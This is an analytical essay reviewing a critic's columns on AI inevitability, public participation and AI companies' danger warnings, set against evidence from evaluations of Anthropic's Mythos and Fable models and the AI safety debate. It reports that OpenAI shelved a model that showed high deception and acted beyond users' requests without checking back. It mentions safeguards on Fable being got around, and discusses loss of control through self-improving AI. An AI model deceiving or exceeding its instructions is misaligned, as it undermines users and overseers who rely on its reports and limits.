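More than half of the panel's members live in Europe or North America. Checking where members live is simple and useful, and a reviewer on an ethics committee might do the same with a project's list of participants. Kherroubi Garcia doesn't conclude that the UN misled anyone. He argues that a Senegalese scientist who moves abroad remains Senegalese and brings the experience of two countries to the work.

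The panel's range of disciplines is a bigger problem for his argument. He finds a "clear bias" towards computer science and engineering, alongside two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. If deferring to companies is a mistake because AI is more than a technical matter, a panel of mostly technical people only partly corrects it. The panel does correct for commercial interest, at least where members don't depend on the companies for money. However, its job is to assess evidence, and it can't make rules.

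### Resisting, refusing, reclaiming and reimagining

His other proposals involve people who aren't experts. In *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) borrows a list of four responses to the inevitability narrative from Tania Duarte and colleagues at We and AI, a volunteer community. The reference in BCcampus' *Against Inevitability* shows that he is the second author of the paper the list comes from, though his column doesn't mention this.

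Resisting means organising against AI technologies and practices that perpetuate injustice. Kherroubi Garcia includes the Hollywood strike among his examples. Refusing is more local or individual, as when a teacher won't use language models in class. Wikipedia's ban on machine-written articles would probably count too. Reclaiming AI means building systems around the needs of a particular community. Reimagining starts from the future people want and draws on neglected traditions of knowledge to design for it. He calls this the most abstract and visionary of the four.

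*Introducing the Resist List* (Ruth and Meyers, 2026) describes an online collection of real projects in these categories. The journalist Karen Hao launched the collection in May 2026 with We and AI and two research organisations. Te Hiku Media in New Zealand built a speech-recognition tool for the Māori language with community consent. A school in Hong Kong is removing the large technology companies' products from its classrooms and trying alternatives, including an open-source substitute for Instagram. According to Tech Policy Press' *The World Is Already Resisting AI*, nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the rich countries that dominate AI.

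The list is good evidence against the idea that people have no choice about using AI, but a collection of examples can't show how often such efforts succeed. The four responses also have conflicting aims. Someone who refuses language models altogether and someone who builds one for a minority language agree that the large companies shouldn't decide, but they may agree on little else.

RAIN's definition of responsible AI has a similar difficulty. It describes an AI lifecycle, from a system's design to its use, that includes "diverse stakeholders who strive for social justice" and inform better narratives and governance. RAIN also hopes for four futures: forms of knowledge that are open to one another, technology in harmony with nature, deliberate social effects, and innovations that meet real needs. This outlines RAIN's values clearly enough and specifies who should take part and what they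 should want, but it gives no test for deciding whether a particular system is responsible. It also doesn't address stakeholders who take part but have a different idea of justice. The most enforceable element is a hope that impact assessments will become common practice and that institutions will answer for their errors.

### The workshop, and what could bind a company

Kherroubi Garcia and nine co-organisers put reimagining into practice at a workshop on 25 June 2026, during the FAccT conference in Montreal. They asked participants to set aside theories about AI and tell stories from their own lives. They started conversations with prompts, often from sources with no obvious connection to technology. RAIN's *Crafting Participatory Tech Futures*, the listing for a later online session, outlines three stages in which participants discuss how imagined futures affect present decisions, describe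 futures they would find meaningful, and work out how to get there.

The organisers repeated the workshop in London on 8 July and online on 20 and 23 July. In *The Crafting Participatory Tech Futures Workshop Series*, Kherroubi Garcia invited participants to contribute to a report on all four sessions. The report does not seem to have come out by early December, so there is little evidence on whether the method produces proposals that a government could use. The participants were also unlikely to be a cross-section of the public, because people who attend a conference on fairness in AI, or pay for an online session about its future, already care about the subject.

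Even an excellent report would not bind any company. *Power to the People?* (2022), a study of participation in AI, warns that exercises run by private or parallel institutions "cannot stand in for democratic politics". Companies can also profit from these exercises. For instance, when volunteers share data to improve machine translation for African languages, a company can use the results in its own products.

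AI companies could also adopt democratic processes of their own. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that they need to, because government action is crucial but insufficient when companies can act faster and AI crosses borders. Such processes would give the public a say sooner than legislation could. But they would depend on the companies' goodwill, since a company that sets one up voluntarily can usually ignore the outcome or end the process.

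People have placed binding limits on companies when they had bargaining power or a law to rely on. The Hollywood writers got a contract because they could withhold their work, but it restricts film studios, not AI developers. The New York and Illinois laws do apply to developers. Kherroubi Garcia blames "centralized, top-down" policymaking for making AI seem inevitable, but state legislatures are fairly centralised, and they produced the rules that AI companies will have to obey. His workshops might do the most good by informing legislation, for example by telling legislators which harms an auditor should look for.

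## Warnings of danger as marketing, and his dispute with AI safety

Legislators deciding which harms auditors should look for will hear about some of them from AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have each publicly said that they withheld a model because of what people might do with it. In *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, Kherroubi Garcia (2026) argues that such warnings are a marketing strategy. This puts him at odds with the AI safety community, which takes many of the same warnings seriously.

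### From IBM's salespeople to Claude Mythos

Gene Amdahl, an engineer who had left IBM to sell his own computers, coined the phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt" (FUD) in the mid-1970s to describe what IBM's salespeople instilled in customers considering his machines. Kherroubi Garcia's next example is Microsoft, whose MS-DOS operating system competed with DR-DOS. In 1996 Caldera, which owned DR-DOS, complained that Microsoft had spread FUD and deliberately made Windows incompatible with DR-DOS. It also accused Microsoft of dampening interest with "vapourware", announcements of products that arrive late or never. Microsoft settled for an estimated $275 million. Its internal memos showed Bill Gates and other executives admitting that DR-DOS was the better product.

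Kherroubi Garcia then turns to AI. In February 2019 OpenAI declined to release GPT-2, a language model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text, because it was worried about malicious uses. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software, to a group of companies under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own weaknesses first.

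His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Technology companies have long used fear to win customers, as IBM and Microsoft did.
2. AI companies now spread fear about their own products, including future ones.
3. A company that warns about its own product looks like the only party able to handle it safely.
4. Outsiders can't easily contradict the company, because the technology is complex and seems to be accelerating.
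5. These companies and their executives want to accumulate wealth, and people should read their announcements in that light.
6. Therefore the warnings are nothing but a way to "manufacture public trust".

The history is sound, but it doesn't support the rest of his argument very well. IBM gave customers a reason to buy from it by frightening them about someone else's computers, whereas being frightened of Mythos gives a customer no such reason to buy from Anthropic. Kherroubi Garcia knows the strategy has changed, and he uses the third premise to explain how it could still work. His explanation is plausible, especially for officials, but he has no evidence for it. Such evidence might look like the Microsoft memos, which revealed that executives believed one thing while the company encouraged customers to believe another, but he cites no comparable memo from an AI company.

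Even if all five premises are true, "nothing but" doesn't follow. A drug company lists side effects partly to protect itself from lawsuits, but the side effects are still real.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, had already described a similar problem without assuming bad faith. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, Vinsel (2021) mostly welcomed the growing number of people writing about technology's problems, but he complained of "criti-hype", criticism that repeats the industry's exaggerations. Someone who warns that an app can control its users' minds, for example, has accepted the most flattering account of how well the app works. Vinsel later complained, according to a summary in Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that academics who denounce technology's harms tend to study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which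 aren't causing those harms.

Vinsel blames critics, while Kherroubi Garcia blames companies. Kherroubi Garcia mostly avoids criti-hype because he doubts the companies' claims instead of repeating them as warnings. He slips once, when he writes that Project Glasswing will prepare the cybersecurity industry for "the threat Anthropic will eventually unleash". He may be joking, but read literally, the remark conflicts with his claim elsewhere in the column that much of today's AI is vapourware, which would pose no threat to prepare for.

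Both ideas apply only if the claims are exaggerated. A critic who repeats a true warning is just passing it on, so it matters whether Mythos was as dangerous as Anthropic said.

### What outsiders found when they tested Mythos

The best early evidence comes from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute had also built a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. However, the network had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off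 alarms, so the institute couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, separately examines Anthropic's claims that Mythos Preview can find software flaws and exploit known ones. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the recent trend, though the data were consistent with anything from three to 13 months. Some of the scores came from Anthropic, but the government institute's tests point the same way.

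The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much on them. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that the Mythos models' abilities "aren't just 'hype'".

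Opinion outside Anthropic was split in unexpected ways. The AI critic Gary Marcus quoted a sceptic who accused Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. But Marcus added, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, that AI doesn't have to be AGI to cause harm. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, had made an explainer video that some people found too alarmist. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he answered that he was "50/50" on the question.

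So Anthropic was right about one of the two abilities and may have overstated the other. GPT-2 is a better example for Kherroubi Garcia. OpenAI withheld the full model at first, then published it nine months later, in November 2019, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

### The release of Fable, and the government's response

On 9 June 2026, the day after the column appeared, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The new model, Claude Fable 5, cost twice as much to use as Anthropic's next most advanced one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the release. This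 timing fits a cynical reading of the company's warnings.

Anthropic reasonably answered that it had always hoped to release such a model once it had strong enough safeguards. Fable 5 came with separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. The events that followed are harder to reconcile with the FUD argument. Three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic objected and said it could comply only by suspending the model for all customers. It later restored access.

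Anthropic's warnings did not persuade the US government that the company was the only trustworthy guardian of its technology, if that was their aim. Officials accepted that the capability was dangerous and then overruled the company on how to handle it.

Another feature of Fable 5 would have suited Kherroubi Garcia's argument much better, but he published a day too early to use it. Anthropic limited the model's help with building advanced language models, saying it was concerned about AI development speeding up. Critics suspected that it wanted to avoid helping competitors. At first, users wouldn't have known when Fable had passed such a request to a weaker model. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic abandoned the secrecy after a backlash. A hidden restriction that is justified as a safety measure but might hold back rivals is closer to what DR-DOS's owners accused Microsoft of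 than any example in his column.

### The rise in attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations on defending themselves and has no AI model to sell. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's forecast on 3 November, when experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses than before. By 24 November the agency had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). In December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

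This is good evidence that AI companies were right to warn about hacking in general, but weak evidence about Mythos. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models. They exploited old weaknesses, and the agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what it saw.

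This partly supports Kherroubi Garcia's position. Anthropic could restrict Mythos but not a model that someone else has given away, so it could never have protected the public by itself. Much of the useful work is installing updates and closing forgotten accounts, which organisations can do without trusting any AI company.

### Whether a warning pays and whether it is true

Kherroubi Garcia asks who gains from a warning about AI. If someone gains, that is a good reason to check the warning, but it doesn't prove the warning false. It is more useful to ask what people lost by giving the warning.

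On 4 June 2026 Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" the development of the most advanced AI. Kherroubi Garcia quotes this as a further example of FUD. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa also doubted the statement, saying he didn't believe it was "a genuine call to slow down". Anthropic had indicated that it wouldn't pause alone, so the statement committed Anthropic to very little. But the statement fits badly with another of Kherroubi Garcia's complaints, that AI companies want people to feel powerless over AI's course. Anthropic wrote that AI systems building their own successors was "not inevitable" and proposed a way to change course, which a company with that aim would not normally do.

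OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra was more expensive. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that it was meant for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it had dropped the release. Ray (2026) explains in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company did so because the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, which would be unusual for a marketing campaign. Still, the decision makes OpenAI look responsible, and the tests were internal, so outsiders have to take its word for the results.

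Reassurance about AI can be self-serving too. In the podcast interview about doomsday scenarios, Jensen Huang also said that "God AI", his name for superintelligence, was so remote that it shouldn't dominate discussions about AI. Huang was attacking effective altruists. Kherroubi Garcia criticises them too, but he declined to join in and instead pointed to Huang's own interest, since a slowdown in AI would cost Nvidia a fortune.

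That was fair of him, but it limits the June argument. If self-interest is enough reason to dismiss Anthropic's alarm, we should dismiss Huang's calm too. We would then learn nothing about the danger from either and would have to listen to people with less to gain.

### The pause letter and existential risk

Some of those people have been warning about AI for years. Kherroubi Garcia quotes the open letter of March 2023 alongside statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He doesn't mention that its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a non-profit and sells no AI. The letter asked companies to give up their next products and said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, which is nearly the reverse of asking the public to trust the companies.

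Not all the signatories were disinterested. Elon Musk launched his own AI company a few months after signing. But FUD is the wrong description of the letter as a whole. Vinsel's criti-hype fits better, because the letter may have advertised GPT-4's power without most of its signatories wanting it to. Even that criticism holds only if the signatories overestimated how far the technology would advance.

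Kherroubi Garcia calls existential risk "speculative". AI safety advocates base their case on the fact that AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building AI. In a June statement, Anthropic told Scientific American's readers that Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company adds to its systems. If AI comes to do all the work of building AI, each generation could build a better one, faster than people can check the results. Anthropic wrote that this "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, says the companies know they might lose control of their models but "are nonetheless racing to fully automate research to outcompete each other".

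This argument has weak points. Code is only part of research, and Giansiracusa thinks the figures show a helpful tool rather than "a great leap". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful system. "Speculative" is therefore a fair word for the last steps of the argument, though calling a risk speculative doesn't settle what to do about it. It is a poor word for the first steps. OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as deceptive and as exceeding its instructions, which is a small example of what the safety community worries about.

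### The argument from eugenics

Kherroubi Garcia also objects to the idea of AGI because, he says, it has roots in eugenics, but he writes only one sentence about this. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the full argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024).

Gebru and Torres trace the race to build AGI to overlapping movements including effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, which hopes to enhance people through technology. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a prominent eugenicist. They argue that the later movements inherited the eugenicists' ambition to produce superior beings and their habit of ranking people by intelligence. They also argue, on engineering grounds, that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can specify the conditions it has to work in. They would rather have developers build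 tools for well-defined tasks.

The usual objection to the historical part is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also developed the statistical concept of correlation, which medical researchers use every day without sharing his politics. We might learn something from the history about what AGI's builders value and whose abilities they have in mind when they write a test, but not whether a machine that matches people at most intellectual tasks is possible, or whether people could control one.

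The engineering argument is much stronger, and it doesn't depend on Galton or Huxley. It also doesn't support the view that existential risk is a distraction. If nobody can test such a system for safety, that is a reason not to build it, which is close to what many people in AI safety say.

Kherroubi Garcia makes a similar mistake with Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea. He introduces Bostrom as a "now-disgraced philosopher" and doesn't discuss the book's argument.

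### Bengio and the UN panel

Yoshua Bengio is a more difficult case for Kherroubi Garcia. Bengio won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and is the world's most cited computer scientist. He signed the pause letter and warns that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He now co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI with the journalist Maria Ressa, according to the United Nations' *Panel Members*. Kherroubi Garcia welcomed this panel in February for its mix of backgrounds.

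Kherroubi Garcia can welcome a panel of 40 people without sharing the views of its chair, Bengio. But he wants readers to trust researchers over executives, and Bengio is a researcher. Bengio has a stake in the subject as co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, but it is smaller than that of a chief executive with shares or of the panel members who work for Google DeepMind and Meta.

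Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, in which scientists review the evidence on AI's risks. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the 2025 edition discussed cyber risk in largely hypothetical terms, while the 2026 edition described real incidents. This suggests that a risk described as "speculative" can soon become real, though it doesn't mean the other risks will.

### Where he stands among the critics

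Kherroubi Garcia's views are closest to those of Gebru, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna. Bender, a linguist, wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper with Gebru and others, and Hanna is a sociologist who works at Gebru's research institute. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and Hanna group together people who predict that AI will destroy the world and people who predict that it will save it, because both assume the technology is enormously powerful. In the June column, he makes a short version of this argument and adds the companies' motives. He is less critical than Bender and Hanna of the technology itself, especially its uses in the life sciences.

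His views are further from those of Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, although he borrows the phrase "AI snake oil", the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the three call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will determine how quickly AI has its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They can therefore doubt a company's forecast and still prepare for the capability it describes. Kherroubi Garcia's FUD argument makes that harder, because he tells readers to see such warnings only as an attempt to win their trust.

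He has more in common with the AI safety community than he acknowledges, since both distrust companies that want to regulate themselves. The Center for AI Safety also criticised Anthropic's position on Fable, arguing that if users could easily get around the safeguards, the government had grounds to step in. But the Center suspects that Anthropic released the model without controlling the danger well enough, whereas he suspects that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Anthropic is badly placed to judge either suspicion itself, but independent testers with access to the models could investigate both.
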